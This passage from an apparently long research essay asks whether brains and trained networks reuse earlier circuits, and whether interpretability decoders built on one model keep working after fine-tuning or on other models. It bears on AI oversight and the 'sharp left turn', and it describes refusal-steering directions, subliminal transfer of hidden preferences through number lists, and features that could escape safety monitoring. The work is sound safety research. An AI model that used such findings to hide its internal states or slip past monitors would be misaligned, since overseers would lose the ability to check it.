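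The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, was more active during exclusion than during play. Earlier work had linked this area to the unpleasantness of pain. Students who reported more distress also had more activity there, with a correlation of 0.88 at one spot. That figure is probably too high, because the sample was tiny and the researchers seem to have found the spot by searching for such correlations. The area was also more active when the students only watched than when they played. Eisenberger and her colleagues thought it was responding to the sight of being left out, but it could equally have been responding to something more general than rejection.

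A later study, *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011), seemed to strengthen the case by using a more painful kind of rejection. People who had recently had an unwanted break-up looked at a photograph of their former partner, and this activated even brain areas that support the sensory side of pain.

Some of the same researchers then reanalysed those data, with 20 more participants, and changed their minds. In *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014) had 60 people feel painful heat or harmless warmth on the forearm, and look at a photograph of their former partner or a friend. The heat and the photograph of the former partner were about equally unpleasant, and both activated the dorsal anterior cingulate and the anterior insula, as in earlier studies. The researchers trained two decoders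 on the pattern of activity across voxels and tested each on people whose data it had not been trained on.

| Decoder | Heat or warmth | Former partner or friend |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect pain | 92% | 59% |
| Trained to detect rejection | 59% | 80% |

Neither 59 percent was significantly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The two patterns were also uncorrelated within the dorsal anterior cingulate and the other pain areas the team examined. The conclusion changed because the team now compared the pattern of activity, having previously compared where activity rose, and not because there were more participants.

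The researchers trained these two decoders partly on the contrast between pain and rejection, which made the decoders more likely to pick up whatever differs between the two. Stronger evidence comes from decoders trained on small regions without that contrast, which also failed to transfer in the pain areas. But the uncertainty around 59 percent extends to 72 percent, so a weak shared component remains possible. Some regions outside the main pain areas, including the striatum and the right temporoparietal junction, did have patterns common to both experiences. Woo and colleagues suggest that these patterns reflect memory, motivation or thoughts about other people.

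The original finding has not replicated well. Labek and Viviani (2024), in *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion*, repeated Cyberball with 26 people and found no effect in the dorsal anterior cingulate, even with a lenient threshold. The areas that responded to exclusion also responded, less strongly, when people just watched the game. Most of the meta-analyses they review found no reliable effect in the dorsal anterior cingulate either. *Words hurt*, a paper on language and pain, still describes social and physical pain as partly sharing the same neural basis.

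### When a shared location is evidence of a shared mechanism

As with arithmetic and topology, overlap in an ordinary scan doesn't show that pain and rejection share neurons. The overlap could also arise because both experiences are surprising and demand attention. If a decoder works on one experience but fails on the other, that is evidence against a shared code. Success on both gives only moderate support for a shared code, as the similar patterns in the mathematicians did. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) also used this kind of test to separate pain that people feel from pain that they see in others.

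Value does better on this test than pain. In 2013 Daniel McNamee, Antonio Rangel and John O'Doherty looked for patterns of brain activity that indicated how much people valued food, money and consumer goods. In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the pattern for value was the same for all three. Lower down, they found separate codes for food and for goods. A decoder trained on the value of food might therefore work for money in the first area but not in the second, a centimetre or two away.

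### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, explains how fixed drives and learned goals fit together by dividing the brain into a learning part and a steering part in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. The learning part "learns from scratch", meaning that its output is useless at first and improves with experience. It makes up more than 90 percent of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and drives, and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning part. On this view, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status largely because their steering parts reward different things.

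The theory explains why the brain has two visual systems. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Byrnes argues that genes can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex because they can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will learn to recognize the shape. So the brainstem has its own simple detector.

People care about abstract things such as debt and professional reputation, even though the steering part has no concept of them. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors, probably in and around the striatum, learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. If a child's early mistakes in front of others cause the steering part to produce an innate distress reaction, an assessor learns which thoughts precede it. Through this learning, the thought of an error in a published paper can trigger the same reaction years later.

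The division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution stacked a mammalian brain and then a human one on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes accepts that the theory was wrong but says his own doesn't depend on it. He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts, which then evolved together.

Other objections are harder to answer. The boundary is probably not as clean as the theory requires. In 2014 Cory Root and his colleagues showed that mice need part of the amygdala for some innate reactions to smells, although Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the part that learns from scratch. There is also little direct evidence for Thought Assessors. Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details". It also reports that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain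 and brainstem, which fits the idea that evolution built many specific instructions into these regions. But this finding could also fit other theories in which these regions perform many specialized tasks.

### Predicting contraception and asceticism

An observer who had studied the reward circuits of early humans could have named most of the drives behind modern life. Soares's own example is contraception. The circuits reward sex whether or not conception follows, so the observer could also have reasonably inferred that this drive would not stop people from having sex without conceiving if they ever found a way. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* notes that some methods of contraception already existed 100,000 years ago.

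But this prediction covers only what people would be willing to do, not why they would do it. Many people use contraception because they want to finish a degree or give more to the children they already have. Those reasons depend on schools, wages and plans that the map could not contain. The map would also have shown circuits for parental care, but not how many children people would want once they could choose.

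Asceticism is a harder case because the person acts against a drive that still works. When someone fasts for religious reasons, their hunger neurons should respond to falling energy stores much as they would in any other hungry mammal. A monitor attached to those neurons would correctly detect hunger, but the observer, using it to predict behaviour, would expect the person to look for food and would be wrong until the fast ended.

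Byrnes's theory can explain the fast once it has happened. The person may have learned to associate fasting with approval, or with a reward after death, and the value of that thought outweighs the hunger. This explanation is plausible, but the theory could explain a feast just as easily, so it doesn't predict the fast. To predict it, the observer would have to find out what the person believes about God, and that belief is in the part of the brain that learns.

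## Reuse of earlier circuits in trained networks

Artificial neural networks are easier to map than brains. A network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Researchers can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, at any stage of training and record the activity of every unit in it. They can map a network before it learns a skill and check how much of the map is still accurate afterward.

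### A network that learned to read

Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues, including Dehaene and Cohen, used this approach to simulate neuronal recycling in *Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words* (2021). Their model was a convolutional network, a type of image-recognition network whose layers loosely correspond to the stages of the ventral visual cortex. They first trained it to identify pictures of objects and scenes, then to recognize 1,000 written words in different positions, sizes, fonts and cases.

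A small group of units came to respond selectively to words. According to *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021), a summary by CEA, the French research organization behind the work, disabling these units specifically impaired reading, much as damage to the word area does in people. *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method for newer models that process both images and text. Word-selective units are found by comparing responses to images of words and of non-words, as with a functional localizer, and are then used to model the reduced activity in dyslexic readers' word areas.

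Hannagan and colleagues also tested whether connections could explain why the human word area is always in the same place. In some networks, every unit in the last internal layer connected to the word outputs, while in others only a subset did. The restricted networks reproduced the properties of the human area particularly well. But the researchers imposed the restriction themselves, so the result shows only that such a restriction could be enough. The model also leaves out speech sounds, which affect how people's visual cortex represents words.

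Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, extended the experiment to several writing systems. They started with a network trained to recognise 1,000 categories of picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained some copies of it on the same pictures plus 1,000 words, and control copies on the pictures alone for just as long. The second-to-last layer had 40 to 100 word-selective units in the networks trained on words, compared with an average of 4.2 in the controls. Most of the word-selective units were therefore probably not selective for words before that training.

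Learning words hardly harmed the networks' object recognition. They identified 36.8 percent of the pictures correctly before they learned words and 36.4 percent afterward, when they also recognized about nine in ten of the test words. This resembles the finding from northern India that literacy doesn't reduce the brain's response to other pictures. However, the researchers kept the pictures in the training material, which helps prevent a network from losing an old skill and so makes harm less likely to appear. This is still a fair way to model children, who keep looking at objects while they learn to read.

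*Topographic Neural Networks show neural recycling of labile units during reading acquisition*, a student thesis from Radboud University, also trained a network on natural images first and written words later, but its network then performed worse on other kinds of image. Some of the new word units had not been selective for any category before, and others had been selective for faces. The use of unselective units fits the French study of six-year-olds, in which words seemed to recruit uncommitted cortex, but the loss of face units fits the human evidence less well. Since similar models can show either harm or no harm, we can't use them to determine how much competition takes place in a child's brain.

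### What a map of the object network would have shown

Before the object network was trained on words, its units' preferred categories would not have shown which units would later be used for reading. A map of finer similarities might have predicted this better. *Unveiling the origin of the word-specific area with the object space model*, a conference abstract, reports that networks trained only on objects can tell words apart fairly well. Objects that such a network represents as similar to words also produce stronger responses in the human word area. Reading itself might have caused that pattern in people, but the abstract reports the same effect in macaques that had presumably never seen words.

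Agrawal and Dehaene also found that the code for letter position changed between layers. In the first layer, every word-selective unit responded to a letter at a fixed place in the image. In the second-to-last layer, 83 percent of these units responded to a letter's position within the word, such as second from the start, wherever the word appeared. The researchers attribute this change to units in the layers between, which respond to a letter at a particular distance from a blank space. A decoder that used fixed places in the image would therefore have worked in the first layer but not in the later one.

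The networks also shared units between scripts. In a network trained on English and French, almost every unit selective for one language also responded to the other, yet a decoder could still identify the language from the network's activity. In a network trained on English and Chinese, 75 percent of the Chinese-selective units also responded to English. Researchers could still read the content despite the shared location, but they needed a new decoder.

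The stable score on objects is weak evidence that a decoder built earlier and left unchanged would have done as well, because the network's output connections could adapt throughout training. These networks are also much simpler than current AI systems, so they are more useful as models of reading than as evidence about AI.

### How researchers extract a direction from a base model

Language models provide more direct evidence. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. General training first produces a base model, and fine-tuning adapts it with further training. A reasoning model is fine-tuned to write out its working before it answers. Reasoning models often backtrack: they abandon a line of reasoning, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. Backtracking accounts for a substantial part of their advantage over base models.

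Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* whether fine-tuning builds this behaviour from scratch. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

At each layer, a model's internal state for a token is a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A latent direction is a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept or behaviour. To find one for backtracking, Ward and colleagues generated 300 problems and had the reasoning model solve them. GPT-4o, another language model, labelled the sentences in which it backtracked. The researchers then ran the same written solutions through the base model and recorded its internal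 state at layer 10 of 32. They used tokens about 8 to 13 positions before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The direction is a difference between two averages:

v = (average state before backtracking) − (average state overall).

Suppose the state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) before backtracking and (1, 1) overall. Then v would be (2, 0), because only the first number differs between the two averages. To steer a model along v, researchers add a multiple of v to the model's internal state while it generates text. If the behaviour changes, the model probably uses v, or a direction close to it, to produce that behaviour.

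### What steering does before and after fine-tuning

Steering with the base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack much more often. That direction worked about as well as one extracted from the reasoning model. Neither direction made the base model backtrack, even when added in large multiples.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so the angle between them was about 42 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost certainly be close to perpendicular, so the models share much of the code. But we should expect considerable similarity because both models began with the same parameters, and a 42-degree angle also means that some of the code could have changed.

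Ward and colleagues compared the effect with those of several other disturbances to the reasoning model. Random noise produced some extra backtracking, but less than the direction extracted from the base model. Directions based on other parts of the solutions, such as steps of deduction or the initial statement of the problem, also had weaker effects. The base model's direction hardly pointed toward the output for the word "wait", so it did not simply make that word more likely.

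The measure of backtracking was crude, however. The researchers counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm", and judged about 83 percent of the sentences flagged this way to be genuine backtracking. GPT-4o classed a smaller share of flagged sentences as backtracking, 63 percent without steering and only 48 percent at the highest steering strength in this comparison. Strong steering may therefore sometimes have made the model write these words without backtracking.

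A map of the base model would have shown the direction's location correctly and its code roughly correctly, but could not have labelled it "backtracking", because the base model did not use it for that. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction represents something more abstract, which fine-tuning connected to a new behaviour. It might be something like doubt, but nobody has established this. If Ward and colleagues are right, the change resembles the case of the monkeys whose distance neurons also came to represent prices, except that we don't know what the direction originally represented.

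Someone with only the base model would also have had trouble finding the direction, because Ward and colleagues knew which states to average from solutions the reasoning model had already written. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues had a similar advantage when they looked back through the children's early scans.

The direction also would not have been a reliable warning of backtracking, because it was active in much of the reasoning model's ordinary text and the model sometimes backtracked without it. A direction can influence a behaviour without reliably predicting it, especially if it is only one of several causes, as the researchers suspect. They tested a single model and present the result as proof that such reuse can happen. It remains unknown how much of the rest of reasoning depends on earlier directions.

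### A claim of global reorganization

Evidence from more models suggests that reasoning training has broader effects. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) compares base and reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on four benchmarks. It treats a chain of reasoning as switches between discrete internal states, each with its own typical pattern of change over time. The reasoning models switched between states in more differentiated patterns, and the paper concludes that fine-tuning "globally reorganizes latent dynamics".

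This doesn't contradict Ward's result, because the two studies measure different things. A model could keep most of its old directions but use them in a new order and for different lengths of time, which is much how Anderson's theory describes the brain. An observer's map of individual directions could then stay accurate while a map of their usual sequence became outdated.

Another finding in the paper is evidence against a complete replacement. Base models did better on difficult problems when the researchers transplanted the dynamics of reasoning models into them, which would be hard to explain if the two kinds of model had incompatible internal codes. The evidence that the states are real is less direct. Swapping the states made the researchers' description of the network worse at predicting its next step. This shows that the states are useful in the description, but not that the network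 depends on them. The transplant is better evidence because it changed what a model could do.

### Following features through training

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can miss what happens during fine-tuning. To follow the whole process, researchers need to recognize the same feature, a pattern of internal activity that represents something, in many snapshots of the model. Tracking individual units is unreliable because a network can represent more features than it has units, so each unit takes part in many features.

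A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes each internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers could train one for each snapshot and match the lists. But *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that this is error-prone, since autoencoders that start from different random settings learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one list for all snapshots together. It approximates the network's state for token x at snapshot t as

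aₜ(x) ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,ₜ + bₜ,

where fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is on that token, dᵢ,ₜ is the feature's direction and strength at that snapshot, and bₜ is a constant. Each feature has a single activity value per token, shared by all snapshots, but its direction and strength can vary. The tokens that activate a feature indicate its content, while its direction is part of the code.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two open Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It used 32 snapshots between the random starting network and the end of training at step 143,000. The list of features had 98,304 entries for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one.

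Most features followed one of two histories. Some were present in the random network, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. The others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent features, began to form mainly around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various times afterward. In the smaller model, most emergent features were present in more than 60 percent of the snapshots. The maximum for a feature that appeared at step 1,000 is 66 percent, because 21 of the 32 snapshots date from then or later. Most of these features therefore lasted nearly to the end of training once they had formed.

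The features' directions were much less stable at first. Around step 1,000, most features turned so sharply that their old and new directions were almost perpendicular. After that they turned gradually, and their final directions still noticeably resembled the ones they had just after the sharp turn. The sharp turn came less than 1 percent of the way through training, when the models had mainly learned how often words occur and which ones tend to follow one another. It did reorganize the networks, but at a point when they couldn't yet do much.

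Some later features seem to build on earlier ones. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If "Ada Lovelace" occurs earlier in a text, they help the model predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". Earlier research had shown that induction depends on mechanisms that track previous tokens, so this order is consistent with the model reusing an older function that stays in place. More complex features also tended to reach full strength later, although the correlation in a sample of 100 was modest (r = 0.31).

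*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares two or three snapshots at a time. One feature detected the fragment "-ists", as in "capitalists", after both 1 billion and 4 billion tokens of training, approximately. These points are roughly steps 500 and 2,000 of Pythia's training, before and after the turn that Ge and colleagues observed, so a feature's content can survive such a change even if its direction does not. Another feature, which detected "man", mattered at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but had almost no effect at 4 billion. Comparing only the first and last snapshots would have wrongly suggested that it was in steady use. The paper also finds that detectors for particular tokens developed into more abstract ones, including after the model's accuracy had stopped improving.

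### How feature tracking could miss replacement

Suppose that during training a network replaces a circuit that marks plural nouns along one direction with a different circuit that marks the same nouns along another. Because both circuits respond to the same tokens, a crosscoder could describe them as a single feature that changed direction. The sharp turn around step 1,000 might include many such cases.

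Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to combine unrelated features, because their different patterns of activity would conflict. This is convincing for unrelated features, but it doesn't apply to an old mechanism and its successor if both respond to the same things. In rare cases, the crosscoder instead split what seemed to be one very active feature into several similar ones. If a split falls between early and late snapshots, researchers might mistakenly think that an old feature vanished and a new one took its place.

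The researchers also found that features with greater strength in the crosscoder tended to be easier for a simple decoder to detect, with an average correlation of −0.87 between strength and decoding error. Because they trained a new decoder for each snapshot, this is evidence that the content was readable at each stage, but it doesn't show that an old decoder would have kept working.

Ge and colleagues found something closer to replacement when they studied grammar. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features that recognize plural nouns developed first, followed by features that recognize the phrase between the noun and the verb. Three features of the second kind each had the largest effect on the model's choice of verb at different points in training, even though the task stayed the same. By contrast, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent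 Across Training and Scale*, which tracks circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, emphasizes consistency. Both findings could be right, because a circuit could keep its overall method while some of its parts changed.

Two newer papers extend feature tracking. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders on networks that learn several tasks one after another, which is closer to neuronal recycling than a single long course of general training is. *Learning to Read Out* swaps a language model's readout, the part that converts its internal state into predictions, to separate changes in the readout from changes in the internal state. This is close to attaching an old decoder to a changed network.

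In the Pythia models, a decoder trained at step 2,000 to detect one feature's direction would probably still have picked up a weaker signal at the end of training. A decoder trained at step 500 would have picked up almost nothing, even if the feature still responded to the same words, because the feature's later direction was nearly perpendicular to the one the decoder had learned.

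## Where brains and trained networks differ

Evolution and AI training both improve a system through many small changes, but evolution works under restrictions that AI developers can ignore. Some of these restrictions help explain why brains reuse old circuits. The experiments on reading networks and language models show that trained networks can also reuse circuits, but they don't show how often to expect this.

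### Working ancestors and fresh starts

Every ancestor of a living animal survived long enough to reproduce, so brain circuits could change only through a series of animals whose brains all worked. Evolution could not discard the brain and start over. These limits make reuse likely, because a circuit that the animal still needs must keep working while a new function develops. Developers of neural networks face neither restriction. A network doesn't have to be useful partway through training, and developers can delete a model that performs poorly and start again with random weights (the strengths of the connections between units).

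Fine-tuning starts from an old model's weights, so the new model can reuse the old one's circuits, as the reasoning model did when it learned to backtrack. A model trained from random weights has no older circuit to reuse. According to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a post from the time of GPT-4, developers trained each new AI this way. If such a model resembles its predecessor, it is because similar data and tasks led both to similar solutions, a process called convergence. Similarly, crows' number neurons use much the same code as monkeys' but seem to have evolved separately.

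The distinction matters when an observer tries to reuse an old decoder. After fine-tuning, the observer can attach the decoder at the same layer and test whether it still works. In a separately trained model, it would probably fail even if the model had learned the same concepts. Shuffling the units within a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes, so a particular unit has no reason to do the same job in both models. The observer might know what kind of code to expect but not where to find it, as might someone using a map of the monkey brain to study crows.

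### Whether separately trained models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. In one test, they took 1,024 captioned images and found each image's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and each caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The two lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

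*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that some of the evidence for convergence is an artefact of network size. Global scores, which compare the whole arrangement of items in two models, tend to rise with the number of units per layer even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly re-paired the images and captions and counted only similarity above the level this produced. The correlation between one global score and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

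Even the overlap between neighbours may be coarse. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues increased the number of items to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent, which is still far above chance. The models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. With so many items to choose from, an image model might match a photograph of a car with a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make.

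These disagreements arise partly because the tests differ in strictness, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle*. An item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024, so at least some of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found reflects a stricter test. Shi's team also finds that the corrected global score still trends upward when they compare fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) claims that relationships between items converge globally as well as locally. But its global measure links all the items into a single tree, and about 88 percent of the links that two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so global convergence remains an open question.

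### Carrying a tool from one model to another

Most of that dispute concerns images and text. An observer of AI systems would more often want to apply a finding from one language model to another, and the evidence for convergence between language models is stronger. In Koepke's larger test, the overlap stayed stable between models that handle the same kind of input.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs, they ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the first model's internal states to the second's. They then used the map to transfer several tools. One was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average states for harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to a model's states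 makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Another was a direction for scoring possible answers by how likely they are to be correct.

They measured success as

recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of model's own tool − effect of no tool).

Suppose a model never refuses harmless requests by itself, refuses 80 percent of them when researchers add its own refusal direction, and refuses 43 percent when they add the one carried over by the map. Recovery is then 43/80, or about 54 percent. The average results depended heavily on which prompts the researchers used to fit the map.

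| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, science questions | Correct answers, common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts suited to the tool | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough to raise recovery to 102 percent, while random directions recovered at most 1 percent. Recovery was as good between model families as within them, and a direction from a model with 1 billion parameters gave 101 percent recovery in a model with 70 billion. Much of the difference between these models' codes therefore seems to resemble a change of coordinates.

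Earlier attempts had mixed results. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which directions transferred between families changed behaviour about as much as random ones did. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that simple decoders transferred between two small Pythia models worked reasonably well on most data but needed retraining for code and language data. Armstrong's team blames unsuitable prompts for some of the earlier failures. For example, the ordinary questions in its own study included 600 of the science questions without the candidate answers that the correctness tool evaluates.

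This limits how much the result can reassure someone who expects a sharp left turn. The prompts need no labels, but someone must know which ones to include, and both models must represent what matters about them. If the new model has a kind of thought that the old one could not have, the old model has no corresponding state to map, and none of the 110 pairs tests that case.

### What convergence leaves out

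Training seems to produce the same code most reliably when the task leaves few alternatives. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add, using a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. To add nine-digit numbers, a network had to work in blocks of three digits and carry from one block to the next. Every run on this task produced a code that repeats at regular intervals, so numbers with the same last digit share part of their code. When the numbers were small enough to fit into one token, the network didn't need to carry, and the code varied with the training method and random start.

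Models with a common origin also share details that convergence doesn't reliably reproduce. In subliminal learning, researchers give a teacher model a preference, such as for a particular animal, and have it generate lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers can acquire the preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students favoured the animal more than any control student did. Among those students, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points.

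This contradicts the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must share their starting weights, but it also shows how much a shared origin can matter. However, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so sharing the teacher's internal quirks may matter less.

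Separately trained models can also differ in features that matter for safety monitoring. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports a feature in a Qwen model that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and one in a Llama model that controls agreement with American exceptionalism. Neither feature was found in the other model. The method reserves part of its feature list for differences between the models, which makes it more sensitive to them but could also lead it to exaggerate them.

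More training doesn't always make models more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their random seed. As training went on, the predictions became more similar, then less similar, then slowly more similar again, but small models never reached the last stage. These results cover only predictions, and models can make the same predictions with different internal codes.

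### Wiring rules and individual weights

The human genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, roughly as much as a compact disc, according to *Lost in translation*. Even at one bit per synapse, recording the brain's synapses would take about 100 trillion bits, about 17,000 times as many. *Constructive connectomics* points out that listing every possible connection overestimates the information needed, because real wiring has regularities that a short code can describe. But the genome still has to rely on wiring rules rather than specify each connection. *A critique of pure learning* contrasts large brains with the nervous system of a worm that has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, few enough for its genome to specify every connection.

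Such rules can produce elaborate behaviour. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a spider, which can build a web soon after birth. However, a mutation that changes a rule tends to affect many neurons at once, as the human-specific genes for cortical growth did. Evolution can extend or repeat an existing pattern more easily than it can produce a separate circuit for one ability. The small genome therefore favours both reuse and duplication.

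Training adjusts each weight in a network separately to reduce the error. It can build a special-purpose circuit without having to encode the plan in a small genome, so reuse is less necessary than in evolution. Reuse may still be the quickest solution when the network already has a suitable representation, since connecting it to a new behaviour probably takes fewer changes than building another. A brain can also adjust individual synapses as it learns, so the genome's limited size is more a difference between training and evolution than between training and learning within a lifetime. A child's first year of reading is therefore a better comparison for fine-tuning than the evolution of language is.

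### The cost of wiring and energy

Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, and long ones delay signals. It is therefore more efficient for a new skill to use tissue that already has the right connections, which is probably why reading uses nearly the same patch of cortex in everyone. Reuse also avoids the energy demands of extra tissue, which matter because the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest.

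In most artificial networks, a connection within a layer takes the same resources whichever units it joins, so Hannagan and colleagues had to impose the brain's constraint on connections on their reading network. Developers pay for electricity and chips, but the bill depends mainly on the model's size, and reusing a circuit without shrinking the model saves almost nothing. This makes reuse less likely in artificial networks, although a small model with little spare capacity may still have to reuse circuits.

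### Forgetting when training moves on

Natural selection continues to select for old functions while new ones develop, since an animal that learned to speak but lost its sight would leave few descendants. Training a network on new material adjusts its weights only for what that material requires, so the network can lose an old skill, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old material into the training data, as Agrawal and Dehaene did.

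Forgetting doesn't prevent a network from reusing an old circuit for a new function, and may even make this easier by freeing the circuit from its old one. But it makes the old function less likely to survive alongside the new one. The ear bones that once formed part of a reptile's jaw would then be a better comparison than a brain area with two uses. An observer might find the circuit in the same place as before, but earlier descriptions of its function would be out of date.

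### Features that share units

Features in a network often share units, but a decoder can still tell them apart. Suppose a layer has two units, and feature A pushes their activity toward (1, 1) while feature B pushes it toward (1, −1). Both features use both units, but their directions are perpendicular, so a decoder that adds the two activities detects A but not B. Brains also mix information within neurons, as the macaque recordings of letter strings showed. Shared units are therefore weak evidence of reuse. To establish reuse, researchers need to find a shared direction or a shared computation.

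Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an autoencoder's list of features depends on its random start. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30 percent appeared across different starts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the useful information, and that the unstable ones often divide up the same small set of directions in different ways. If a feature is missing from a new model's list, the model might have lost it, or the autoencoder might have divided the directions differently.

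### Changes of architecture

Human evolution kept the mammalian cortex and most of the cell types it had in earlier primates. AI developers can replace the whole design from one model to the next. If the old weights don't fit the new design, the new model can't reuse them, and a map of the old model can help only if the new one independently learns similar structures.

Some design changes matter much less than others. Fu's team trained several types of network on the same 10 billion tokens of text, and all of them developed number codes with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear decoder scored 85 at recovering a number's last digit from a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. It did nearly as well with two newer designs. With an older design, the LSTM, it scored close to 0 even though the repeating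 pattern was stronger, because variation unrelated to the last digit obscured the pattern. Adding connections that let information skip layers improved the LSTM's score.

Architecture can also make models look alike before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a global similarity of 0.864 between untrained models and only 0.612 between trained ones. Gröger and colleagues showed that unrelated representations can also score high on this measure, but the result is still a reason not to attribute every similarity to learning. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that its data are consistent with real convergence that depends on architecture, though it can't separate the effects of architecture and training data.

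### What each observer can measure

Researchers can record every activation in a network, change any of them and run the same text again to see the effect. Brain scans average over all the neurons in a voxel, and electrodes record from only a small fraction of the brain's neurons.

Scans can make a brain look more stable than it is, because averaging over the neurons in a voxel can hide a complete change in what they encode. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel fire for singular nouns and the other half for plural ones, so that the voxel's signal is the same for both. If the same neurons later came to distinguish past from present tense instead, the voxel might still respond to language exactly as before. A decoder that compares many voxels could detect the change only if the two groups of neurons were unevenly distributed among them.

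Brain imaging shows location best, but location has only a rough equivalent in a network. A layer is a kind of location, and fine-tuning normally leaves the layers in order, so it isn't surprising to find a function in the same layer afterward. The closest parallel between separately trained models may come from *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which finds similar large-scale structure in a small model trained from four random starts, with some differences in how one part developed.

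Interpretability researchers mostly study directions and features, and even a small patch of cortex has enough neurons to hold a very large number of them. Many of those directions could change over 25 million years while the patch stayed in the same place. Similarly, someone who saw only the LSTM's repeating pattern would have expected the Transformer's decoder to work. Brain studies that test decoders on new material are more relevant to interpretability than studies that compare locations, and the two kinds of study can give quite different results, as they did for pain and rejection.

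## What the brain evidence does to the sharp left turn argument

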